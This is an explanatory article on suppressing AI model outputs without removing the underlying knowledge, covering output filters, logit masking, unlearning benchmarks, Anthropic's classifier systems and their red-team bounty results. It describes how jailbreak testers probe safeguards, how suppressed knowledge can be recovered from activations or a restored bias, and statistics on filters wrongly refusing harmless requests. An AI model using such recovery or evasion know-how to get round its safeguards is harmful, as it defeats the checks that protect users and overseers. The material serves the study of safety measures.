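# Suppressing a model's unwanted outputs without removing the knowledge behind them: output filters, masking, added layers and neuron erasure

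## What a model knows and what it says

Output suppression is any technique that blocks an unwanted output of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or makes it less likely, with no guarantee that the knowledge behind the output is gone. A developer might use it to stop a chatbot from giving out a private phone number or explaining how to make a toxic chemical. Removal, by contrast, ends the influence of particular training data or knowledge on the model itself. Removal is much harder to achieve, and a good deal of "machine unlearning" research, despite its name, produces suppression.

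Interest in the problem began with European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a qualified right to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take that right to cover models trained on the data, though this reading is debatable. Scrapping a whole model at one person's request would be disproportionate, because the model was also trained on the data of thousands of other people, so researchers looked for ways to remove one person's contribution. The aim widened with generative models, which compose text or images, whereas older systems picked from a fixed list of labels. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how unlearning research now also tries to control what a model outputs.

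### From weights to probabilities

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training and hold whatever the network has learned. The calculation runs through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. The value a neuron takes for a given input is its activation. Activations change with each input while the weights stay the same, so a method can alter activations without changing any weights.

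The network combines its last activations into one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

A small network with three neurons and three possible answers illustrates every method of suppression. For some input, its neurons have the activations h = (2, 1, 1). Each answer has a row of three weights, one per neuron, and its logit is the sum of the activations multiplied by those weights. Answer A has the row (1, 1, 0), so its logit is 2×1 + 1×1 + 1×0 = 3.

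| Answer | Weight row | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (unwanted) | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | about 0.79 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | about 0.11 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | about 0.11 |

(The probabilities come from e³ ≈ 20.09 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, which total about 25.52 over the three answers. The column adds up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.) Neuron 2 feeds both A and B, so switching it off for A also switches it off for B.

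The last step of a large language model works the same way at a larger scale. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model multiplies its final activations by a table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a logit for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, from which the system draws the next token. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) shows that each token's logit is the final activations times that token's own column of the matrix, which is what the table does for A, B and C. One difference is that a language model writes an answer token by token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step.

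Researchers are less certain where the model stores its knowledge. Many interpret the feed-forward blocks of a language model (the parts of each layer that contain its neurons) as a store of keys and values. A neuron's incoming weights are the key, which detects a pattern in the input. Its outgoing weights are the value, which the block adds to the running calculation in proportion to the neuron's activation. Researchers can also apply the unembedding matrix to the activations of a middle layer and read off a logit for every token, a technique that *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) builds on. An answer may therefore be readable inside the network well before the output layer, even if the model never outputs it.

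### The model and the system around it

The model is the weights together with the architecture, the plan by which they combine. The system is everything that a developer builds around the model: the interface, the standing instructions that the developer adds to each user's prompt, and any filters on what goes in or comes out. People who use a chatbot deal with the system. Bogen and colleagues accordingly sort methods of output suppression into those that modify the trained model and those that leave it alone and modify the system. Four such methods act at different points in the small network:

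- An output filter acts last, when a separate rule or model reads the finished answer "A" and blocks or replaces it.
- Output masking acts between the logits and the choice of an answer, where a fixed rule makes A unavailable however high its logit.
- An added layer acts on the activations or on the logits, altering the numbers as they pass through while the original weights keep their values.
- Neuron erasure and neuron masking act on h itself, erasure by permanently setting a neuron or its weights to zero and masking by scaling the neuron down or switching it off while the network runs.

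To test whether the network still "knows" A in any of the four cases, we need a measurable definition of knowledge. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides one. Each correct answer to a question is paired with each of several plausible wrong ones, and every answer is given a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. K depends on how the answers are scored. An external score may use only the model's token probabilities, whereas an internal score may also use its activations. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks the answers better than any external score does.

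Suppose that A is the true answer but is unwanted. The logits for A, B and C are 3, 1 and 1, which rank both pairs (A against B and A against C) correctly, so K = 1. An intervention then lowers A's final logit to 0 without changing any earlier computation. A now ranks below both B and C, so external K falls to 0. Scores computed from h and the original rows are still 3, 1 and 1, so internal K stays at 1.

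Gekhman and colleagues measured this gap in three open-weight language models, using about 1,700 questions on facts such as who wrote a book or whom somebody married. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For the internal score, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, to predict whether an answer was right. The internal score showed more knowledge than any external score, by an average relative margin of 40%. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

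Nobody had tried to suppress anything in these models. The 40% figure may not apply more widely, since the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, and the questions covered only four kinds of relation, each in a single wording. But the result makes it unsafe to assume that a model contains no knowledge of a fact just because it doesn't output it.

### Removal and the retrained reference model

Bogen and colleagues define targeted removal as removing the effect of chosen training data from a trained model, and targeted suppression as keeping chosen content out of a model's outputs. Achieving one does not guarantee the other.

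A model's weights contain no entry marked with a person's name that a developer could delete like a row in a database, and nobody knows how to find and cut out the exact trace of one training example. A developer can, however, delete the example from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers therefore use a retrained reference model, the one that would have resulted from training without the unwanted data, as the standard for removal. The examples whose effect should disappear form the forget set, and those on which behaviour should stay the same form the retain set.

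Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, state the standard formally. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. Training involves chance, so retraining on D without F could yield many slightly different models, each with some probability. An unlearning procedure is exact if the models it yields follow the same probability distribution as the retrained ones. Since this is rarely attainable at scale, a looser version asks only that

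Dist(unlearned, retrained) ≤ τ

where Dist is some measure of the distance between the two distributions and τ is a tolerance fixed in advance. One may measure the distance between weights or between behaviours. The baseline is always retraining without F.

The small network shows why that choice matters. Suppose that retraining it without the forget set would give logits of 1, 1 and 1, so that the reference model produces each answer a third of the time. A method that drives A's probability to zero has then overshot, and its perfect score for "forgetting" is a sign that it did something other than removal. Now suppose that an engineer keeps the original network and subtracts 2 from A's logit. The outputs match the reference exactly for this input, but neuron 1 still has an activation of 2, A's row is still (1, 1, 0), and anyone who deletes the subtraction gets the old answer back. The distance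 between the two models' behaviours is zero on this input, so a researcher would have to try other inputs or look inside the network to find the difference.

Retraining is expensive, so few developers do it. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes the usual substitute, which is to adjust the existing weights to minimise L_forget + λ·L_retain. The forget term penalises the model for traces of the forget set, the retain term penalises it for getting worse at everything else, and λ sets the balance between them. The retrained model is the stated goal, but it appears in neither term.

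Bogen and colleagues put quotation marks around "gold standard", the common description of retraining, because retraining removes only data that someone can identify in the training set. It doesn't control what a model infers from the remaining data.

### Silence as evidence

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) used small networks to study how much an observer can learn about a model's weights from the absence of an output. Each network compresses 16 input features into four hidden values and is trained to reconstruct all 16 from them. After that training, they penalised the network for reporting one target feature, while it continued to report the others. They looked most closely at 100 networks in which the target and another feature pointed in opposite directions along the same axis, so that erasing the axis would have destroyed both.

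The penalty reduced the target's output to near chance at separating inputs that contained the target from inputs that did not. It scored 0.505 on a measure of separation where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then restored only the output's bias, a constant that the network adds to the output whatever the input (the engineer's −2 is another), and the measure of separation rose to 0.815. The recovery was partial. At a threshold that allowed about 1% false alarms, the restored output caught 35.5% of the inputs that contained the target.

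The authors had frozen the weights that produce the hidden values, which, as they acknowledge, guaranteed that the target would survive inside the network. When they let those weights change too, in 30 networks of the same kind, restoring the bias achieved nothing (0.501), and the score of a simple probe of the hidden values fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible classifiers could still find some traces of the target. The same penalty on the output can therefore leave the feature almost intact or badly weakened, depending on which weights can change, and the feature's absence from the output is poor evidence of either.

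### Suppression under the name of unlearning

In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for large language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort methods by whether their designers intend to remove knowledge or suppress it. Only two families aim to remove it. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set to make its answers less likely. Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model on the unwanted material and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. All the other methods in their table aim at suppression, including adding modules, pruning neurons that seem to carry the unwanted knowledge, changing the logits, and blocking particular answer tokens during generation.

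Even gradient ascent may suppress knowledge rather than remove it. A survey by Ren and colleagues discusses an experiment with questions about invented authors, divided into a forget set, a retain set and a set the model had never seen. All three sets came from the same source, and the model's internal activations for them looked alike before unlearning. Afterwards, the retained and never-seen questions still lay close together, but the forget questions had moved far away from both. If the model had lost the data, the forget questions should have looked like the never-seen ones. The survey interprets this to mean that the model still recognises the forget set and responds to it with bad answers. The evidence comes from one artificial benchmark, but the survey also finds no theory or direct experiment showing that gradient ascent removes anything. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang and Lee, 2026)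 tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and likewise concluded that most only suppress knowledge.

Yoon and colleagues argue that five kinds of work researchers call "unlearning" need other names: lowering the likelihood of chosen outputs, scrambling the activations for chosen inputs, overwriting a fact with a replacement, training the model to refuse, and intervening only while the model runs. The last kind, which covers filters and rules on token choice, leaves the weights unchanged. None of the five aims to match a model retrained without the unwanted data. Such a model would not necessarily refuse; it might guess, or answer correctly from other data.

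In their example of what such methods miss, a developer trained a model, without permission, on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems. If asked to make the model unlearn the solutions, the developer could make it refuse those exact problems. But if the solutions had also made the model better at mathematics in general, that improvement would remain, even though it is part of the influence that removal should end.

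One objection to the strict definition is that hardly anyone can check whether a method meets it, since nobody is going to retrain a frontier model for every deletion request. Yoon and colleagues accept that such retraining won't happen. They argue that researchers without a retrained model to compare against should either name the best substitute they have and defend it, or claim suppression and have their work judged as that. They would tolerate "unlearning" as an umbrella term if qualifiers tied each claim to a particular guarantee. Bogen and colleagues use the word for both removal and suppression, but they concede that suppression methods look more like alignment, the training that steers a model towards acceptable behaviour, than like unlearning. Ren and colleagues think suppression can be the better choice where the only concern is what users see in normal use, whereas a data protection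 law may demand strong guarantees of removal.

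## Output filters that read what the model produces

An output filter blocks or replaces answers that break the developer's policy. It interferes less with the guarded model than the other three methods do, because it changes only what reaches the user. If a filter blocks the answer "A" from the small network of three neurons, the network's activations, weights and logits stay the same. A researcher who could read the network's own probabilities would still find a probability of 0.79 for A, so external K and internal K would both still be 1.

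### From an answer to a decision

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, write the basic procedure as a formula. ("Guardrail" is a common name for a filter or instruction that a developer puts around a model.) If y is the model's answer, the user receives

G(y) = y if S(y) ≤ τ, and nothing otherwise

where S(y) is the filter's estimate of how risky the answer is and τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. Suppose that a user asks a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical and the model writes a complete answer, which the filter scores at 0.93. With the threshold at 0.80, the system withholds the answer. It can show a refusal in its place, or pass the request to a different model and show that model's answer. An explanation of the periodic table might score 0.02, and the system would release it unchanged.

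Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still generating it, so there is no finished text to score. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a classifier that instead computes a new score after every token. Each score estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, given the part generated so far. The system stops the answer as soon as one score passes the threshold, but the user keeps the text already shown. Because stopping can't be undone, the researchers gradually shifted the training from the score at each token to the highest score reached so far, which penalises the classifier for a high score at even one ambiguous word.

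The software around the classifier has to work too. While outside testers were trying an early version, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

An input filter checks the user's request in the same way, before the model answers. Developers often use both kinds of filter together, and several of the experiments below tested the combination.

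### What computes the score

The simplest filter is a keyword rule, which blocks any text that contains a listed word, such as a name on a fixed blocklist. Such rules are fast, and anyone can see why they blocked something. But *THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that they block harmless text and miss harmful text. A rule against "poison" would block first-aid advice and let through a dangerous recipe that never used the word.

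A trained classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. It can be quite small, and the fastest ones need only a few hundredths of a second per text. A developer can instead give a large language model a written policy and ask whether a text violates it, or train a language model for the job, as Meta did with its Llama Guard series. Language models take more account of context but cost more to run.

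Most guard models give a verdict without an explanation. Wen and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 to add one, using explanations written by larger models. They measured the result by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that really are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the filter flags), which is high only when both are high. Averaged over four datasets, F1 rose from 64.4% to 74.8%. However, a control version trained on the labels alone reached 72.3%, so about three quarters of the gain came from the extra training data rather than the explanations. The guard writes its explanation after its verdict, so the explanation can't change the verdict, though it may help a human reviewer.

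Keyword rules, classifiers and guard models all work from text. A probe can instead use the guarded model's own activations, which the model computes anyway. In the small network, the activations were h = (2, 1, 1). A linear probe with the weights (1, 0, −1) would compute 1×2 + 0×1 − 1×1 = 1, and the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, would turn this into a risk score of about 0.73. The probe leaves h unchanged, and the system uses the score to decide whether to continue.

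Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a more elaborate probe on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The probe has 12.6 million weights, compared with the model's 8 billion. It ran in under a millisecond, while the model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate an answer. The probe's F1 score was 83.5% on the AEGIS 2.0 dataset, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 99% on a third dataset. WildGuard, a separate guard model with 7 billion weights, scored 81.9% on AEGIS 2.0 and 84.4% on BeaverTails, where the best guard model reached 89.9%.

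The 99% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used only plainly worded requests from that dataset and left out the ones designed to get past safeguards. They also trained and tested the probe on parts of the same datasets, and took the guard models' scores from other papers. But roughly matching a model several hundred times larger would still be useful, because the probe saves time. The main practical limit is that only whoever runs the model can use a probe as a filter, since a company that rents a model over the internet can't see its activations.

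### Rare harm and the choice of threshold

Any filter that scores text lets some harmful answers through and blocks some harmless ones. Lowering the threshold for blocking lets fewer harmful answers through but blocks more harmless ones.

The rate at which a filter wrongly blocks harmless requests matters more when harmful requests are rare. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones will catch 95 harmful requests and miss 5. It will also block about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than 9% of the roughly 1,095 requests it blocks will be harmful.

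Although this filter would be good by most standards, it would make more mistakes than there are harmful requests to catch, because there are so many harmless ones. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same filter would catch 9,500 of them and wrongly block 990 harmless ones, so about 91% of its blocks would be correct. A developer who reports only the 95% therefore leaves out the wrongful blocks, which are most of what users will notice. Where harmful requests are rare, a block is also weak evidence that the person who made the request meant harm.

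Whether 1,000 wrong refusals are acceptable to get 95 right ones depends on how much harm the 95 prevent. A developer might accept that ratio for chemical weapons but not for rude jokes.

Kumar and colleagues measured how often 22 filter set-ups missed harmful content or blocked harmless content, and how much delay they added. They used five collections of harmful prompts and five of mostly ordinary ones, including PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on PHTest but scored 0.010 on SAGE, a set of harmful prompts, so it seems to have avoided wrong blocks on PHTest by blocking very little. It did much better on long harmful prompts, scoring 0.773. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model told to reason step by step before deciding, scored 0.986 on SAGE and 0.857 on PHTest.

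Delay varied far more than accuracy did. The fastest small classifier took about 0.04 seconds per prompt, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 8 seconds when it reasoned first. An 8-second wait before every answer would make most chatbots unpleasant to use. Reasoning did not always help, either. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's average delay on harmful prompts rose to 4.8 seconds, from 1.5 seconds with a detailed instruction alone, and its F1 fell slightly on four of the five harmful collections.

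Moving the threshold of a single filter with fixed scores can only exchange one kind of mistake for the other, but nothing in principle prevents one filter from being better than another in every respect. The paper's conclusion that reducing the risk of missed harm necessarily makes a filter less useful or less convenient therefore holds only for the first case. In the paper's own results, Enkrypt AI's filter beat Guardrails AI's on all ten collections and was also faster. All the authors work for Enkrypt AI, so that comparison needs independent confirmation.

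### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tried to build better filters by defining more explicitly what they should block. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to restrict and which to permit. For chemical weapons, restricted content includes purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while permitted content includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications.

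The researchers then had a language model without safety training write requests and answers for every category on both lists. They translated and rephrased these to produce more examples, then added simulated attempts to get round the safeguards, along with a large pool of harmless requests. They trained two language models on this data, one to classify inputs and one to classify outputs. When a new danger appears, a developer can change the rules and generate new training data.

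The permitted list is meant to limit wrong refusals. A category such as "cyber abuse" contains harmful requests alongside legitimate ones from defenders, journalists and victims, so a classifier that learns only to recognise the topic will block them all. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) gives this explanation in describing an openly available input filter built on the same principle.

Sharma and colleagues report two impressive results, each for a different system. For the first, a prototype, they invited 405 people to try to extract forbidden answers for rewards of up to $15,000, and estimate that 183 took an active part. Participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that defeats a model's safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. After an estimated effort of more than 3,000 hours, none of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten test questions with even half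 the detail an unguarded model would give, though participants did extract some harmful information. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, too much for commercial use.

The second system used a smaller model as the classifier, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. It blocked 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, all of kinds that the researchers had kept out of its training, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Some of those refusals may have been justified, but if harm is as rare as in the example above, most were probably mistakes. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A company could afford to deploy this system, but the 3,000 hours of human testing had been done on the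 prototype.

A further comparison found that the filters reduced harmful answers much more than the model's own safety training did. The researchers used a random tenth of the prompts that people had tried on the prototype. A model with no safety training gave sufficiently detailed harmful answers to about 16% of them, and training the model to refuse lowered this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without safety training because these people had been trying to beat a guarded system and had often softened their questions to do so.

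A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to make the filters harder to defeat while using less compute. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. This makes sense because an answer such as "yes, the second one" means nothing without its question. The change made the system harder to defeat, but it used 50% more compute because the exchange classifier was a larger model than the old output classifier.

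Arranging the filters in two stages reduced the computation required. A linear probe on the guarded model's activations scores every exchange as the model generates its answer. The answer continues unless the score is high, in which case the system runs a separate classifier and combines the two logits, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Many false alarms from the probe are tolerable because a high score leads only to a second check. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

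A linear probe needs much less computation than a separate guard model. By the paper's estimate, a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a guard model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion.

Each training exchange has a single label, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would raise the probe's scores on those sentences too. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word couldn't stop an answer. Without either change, the probe missed more harmful exchanges.

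Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious failures found per 1,000 attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

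(A serious failure is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.)

The paper reports that the new system cuts the compute needed by a factor of 40, but that is relative to the exchange classifier. Relative to the older system, the factor is just under 30. If the older system added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the new one would add less than 1%.

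The improvement in wrong refusals is much less clear. The paper compares its 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own version of the older system refused only 0.073%, and the two systems without a probe refused fewer queries than the final one. The paper also reports that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious failure. At the older system's rate, they would have found three or four. This suggests the final system is stronger, but a difference this small could easily be luck. The researchers all worked at Anthropic, whose product they were testing, although government institutes also tested versions of it.

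The base-rate problem remains even at a refusal rate of 0.05%. That is 500 refusals per million queries, and if only 100 of the million were harmful, at least 400 of the refusals would be wrong.

### When a filter passes an unlearning test

If filters can be this effective, they should do well on the standard tests for unlearning, even though they remove no knowledge from the model. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* by trying simple instructions and filters on three benchmarks designed for methods that change a model's weights.

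The first benchmark measures how familiar a model seems with the Harry Potter books. The researchers put a short instruction before each question, telling the model to answer as if it had never heard of the books. This halved the familiarity score of the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, but 20 steps of retraining lowered it more. GPT-4, which follows instructions more reliably, did better with the instruction alone than every Llama 2 model, including the retrained ones. The instruction also reduced the smallest Llama 2 model's accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense from 58% to 19%.

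On TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, the instruction had no effect. So the researchers added an output filter to withhold any answer about an author the model was supposed to forget. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of forget-set questions on which the filter withheld the answer, and the second is the share of other questions that the system still answered correctly.

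| Filter | 2 authors to forget | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked yes or no | 95% / 99.8% | 97.5% / 99.6% | 92.2% / 99.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, asked yes or no | 82.5% / 75.3% | 99.5% / 9.9% | 92.5% / 21.2% |
| Llama 2 7B with a trained classifier on top | 97% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 97% / 93% |
| Keyword match on the author's name | 100% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 92% / 100% |

With ten authors to forget, the untrained Llama 2 filter caught nearly everything it should have, but it also blocked about nine in ten of the answers it should have let through. It would have ranked first on forgetting alone. The keyword match did extremely well on TOFU because nearly every question names exactly one author, but the researchers say it is unlikely to work in general.

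The third benchmark, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions to test expert knowledge that might help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. An output filter is useless here because the model outputs only a single letter, which contains no information about the subject of the question. The researchers filtered the questions instead, and told the model to give a random wrong answer to any question the filter flagged.

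The filter lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 47.5%. RMU, an unlearning method that changes the weights, lowered it much further, to 31.2%. But RMU had no effect on the chemistry questions, where the filter lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 35.3%. RMU also lowered accuracy on ordinary virology questions that the model was supposed to keep answering, from 52.4% to 25.9%, while the filter lowered it only to 48.2%. Methods that change the weights can therefore also cause a form of over-blocking, which can be more severe than a filter's.

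The filters changed no weights, so a benchmark on which a filter scores well can't show that another method has removed knowledge. Thaker and colleagues draw the same conclusion and call for measures that examine the weights directly to support any claim that changing the weights is better. The keyword filter also exposed a fault in one of TOFU's measures, which divides by the probability the model assigns to a reworded correct answer. Most of the reworded answers contained the author's name, so the filter gave them a probability of zero and the measure was undefined.

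TOFU includes a stricter test, which checks whether the model's scores resemble those of a retrained reference model. The researchers concede that their filters would fail it, because a model that had never seen the authors would guess about them, whereas the filtered system withholds its answers. They argue that ordinary users could never apply the test because they have no retrained model to compare with. This is reasonable if the aim is to control what users see, but it doesn't support a claim that the knowledge has been removed. The researchers also assumed that users ask honest questions and reach the model only through the developer's system, so their results don't cover people who try to defeat the filter or who have a copy of the weights.

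### One set of weights under two names

In June 2026 Anthropic released a single model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure. Anthropic's announcement and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) both describe Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

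The difference between the products is a set of classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers in Fable's place when the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. The system tells the user when this happens. Because the classifiers act on requests, they are at least partly input filters, but filtering inputs, like filtering outputs, leaves the guarded model's weights unchanged.

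Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive cybersecurity tasks in a mode that blocks flagged responses, and reports that the classifiers prevented it from making any progress. In the same announcement, the company claims that Mythos 5, which has the same weights, has the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Both claims are the company's own, and the tests of Fable 5 involved no attempts to evade the safeguards. But if both are roughly right, someone who judged the model by Fable 5's outputs on those tasks would have concluded that it couldn't do them, while Mythos 5 was doing them for other customers.

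Replacing an answer also makes a wrong block less costly than refusing outright, since the user still gets a reply from a fairly capable model. That may be why Anthropic felt able to set such a cautious threshold. On average, the classifiers took effect in less than 5% of sessions, and at launch they diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. The company acknowledged that this would frustrate some users. (The figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% for the two-stage system, which counted single queries and covered a much narrower range of topics.)

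Anthropic can also lift a filter for one customer and keep it for another, which would be impossible if it had removed the knowledge from the only copy of the weights. The June announcement included plans to give selected biology researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still on.

Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The accompanying technical report, *System Card* (2026), describes the two as configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1's classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still block some harmless uses. According to the card, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 to measure what the model is capable of and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public would encounter.

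## Masking particular words, labels and answers

In output masking, the developer lists particular words, labels or answers in advance, and a fixed rule blocks them in every context. Unlike a trained classifier, the rule does not estimate how harmful a text is.

Masking and filtering overlap. A keyword blocklist runs on text the model has already written, as a filter does, but it behaves like a mask because it only checks for listed strings.

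### Setting a logit to minus infinity

In the small network, where the logits for A, B and C are 3, 1 and 1, a developer can mask A by setting its logit to minus infinity. Since e to that power is zero, A's probability is exactly zero. B and C still contribute about 2.72 each to a total that is now 5.44, so each has a probability of 0.5. Deleting A's probability and sharing out the rest in proportion gives the same result:

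masked probability of y = p(y) / (1 − p(A))

For B, that is 0.107 / 0.213, or 0.5. A mask therefore never changes the ratio between the answers that remain.

It doesn't change the activations either, so a probe that uses A's original weights still gets a score of 3. External K falls to 0 while internal K stays at 1, as with any change that affects only the final logits and puts A last.

Masking is more awkward in a language model because a name usually takes several tokens. A developer who wants to block "David Mayer" can't forbid the token "David" without also blocking every other David. The rule has to be conditional, setting the logit of "Mayer" to minus infinity only when the previous token is "David". The model can still write "David Meyer" or "David J. Mayer", which the rule doesn't cover.

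### Why a masked classifier differs from a retrained one

Suppose the small network classifies photographs as automobile (A), truck (B) or frog (C), and the input is a photograph of a car. If the developer masks "automobile", the network gives truck and frog half the probability each. A network that had never seen a car would probably classify the photograph as a truck. One reason for the difference is that the original training penalised the network whenever it mistook a car for a truck. Those corrections are still in the weights after masking, but a network retrained without cars would never have received them.

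Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, found this pattern in real image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Models retrained without the automobile class labelled most automobiles as trucks. The researchers then used the pattern to build an attack meant to detect whether a model has ever been trained on a given class.

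For each model, a simple classifier was trained to separate trucks from the other remaining classes, using only the model's logit for "truck". When run on photographs of automobiles, the classifier labelled about 90% of them as trucks for retrained models, compared with about 7% to 77% for ten existing unlearning methods. An attacker could use this difference to tell that the unlearned models had once learned what an automobile was.

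The researchers' remedy is to tilt the masked distribution towards similar classes. They multiply each remaining probability by exp(β × s), where s is the similarity between that class and the forgotten one and β sets the strength of the tilt, and then rescale the results to add up to 1. They take the similarity from the angle between the two classes' rows of weights. In the small network, the cosine of the angle between A's row and B's row is about 0.71, and between A's row and C's row it is 0. With β = 2, truck's share is multiplied by about 4.1 and frog's by 1, which gives 0.80 and 0.20. (The paper processes the similarities further before using them.)

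| Distribution for the photograph of a car | Automobile | Truck | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Masked | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Masked and tilted, β = 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Random wrong label, here "frog" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The researchers then briefly trained the model to reproduce the tilted distribution, so their method changes the weights rather than only masking outputs. With β = 0 there is no tilt, and the training target is the masked distribution. That version scored 47.2 on the attack measure, compared with about 90 for retrained models. With β = 10 the score was 82.1. With β = 20 it overshot to 98.6, and accuracy on the classes the model was meant to keep fell from about 94% to 78%.

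The older tests would not have revealed the problem. The untilted version never classified the forgotten class correctly, and it scored 99.94 on a standard test of whether a model has seen particular examples, almost the same as the retrained model's 100. Even with the tilt, a stronger attack could distinguish the model from a retrained one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, deliberately chose the untilted distribution as their training target to improve on methods that teach a model random wrong labels. Training a model to label a car as a frog with certainty also disturbs what it has learned about frogs and trucks. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the training penalty into two parts. One part penalizes any probability left on the forgotten class, and the other penalizes any change in the ratios between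 the remaining classes. The method needs only examples of the class to be forgotten, which is useful if the company no longer has the rest of the training data.

Keeping the ratios fixed makes sense if the aim is to leave the rest of the classifier unchanged. But Zhou and colleagues also say that the outputs should be as close as possible to those of a retrained model, and the results of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues suggest that fixed ratios are a poor way to achieve this. A user who sees only the top label might never notice the difference from a retrained model, but it matters to anyone who has to verify a claim that the model no longer reflects the deleted data.

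### Google Photos and the label "gorilla"

The best-known mask in a consumer product dates from 2015, when Jacky Alciné, a software developer, discovered that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. In *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023), two former Google employees said that the training data had contained too few photographs of Black people.

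For its 2018 article *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind*, WIRED tested Google Photos on 40,000 images that included many animals. The app found pandas and poodles easily, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked all four words.

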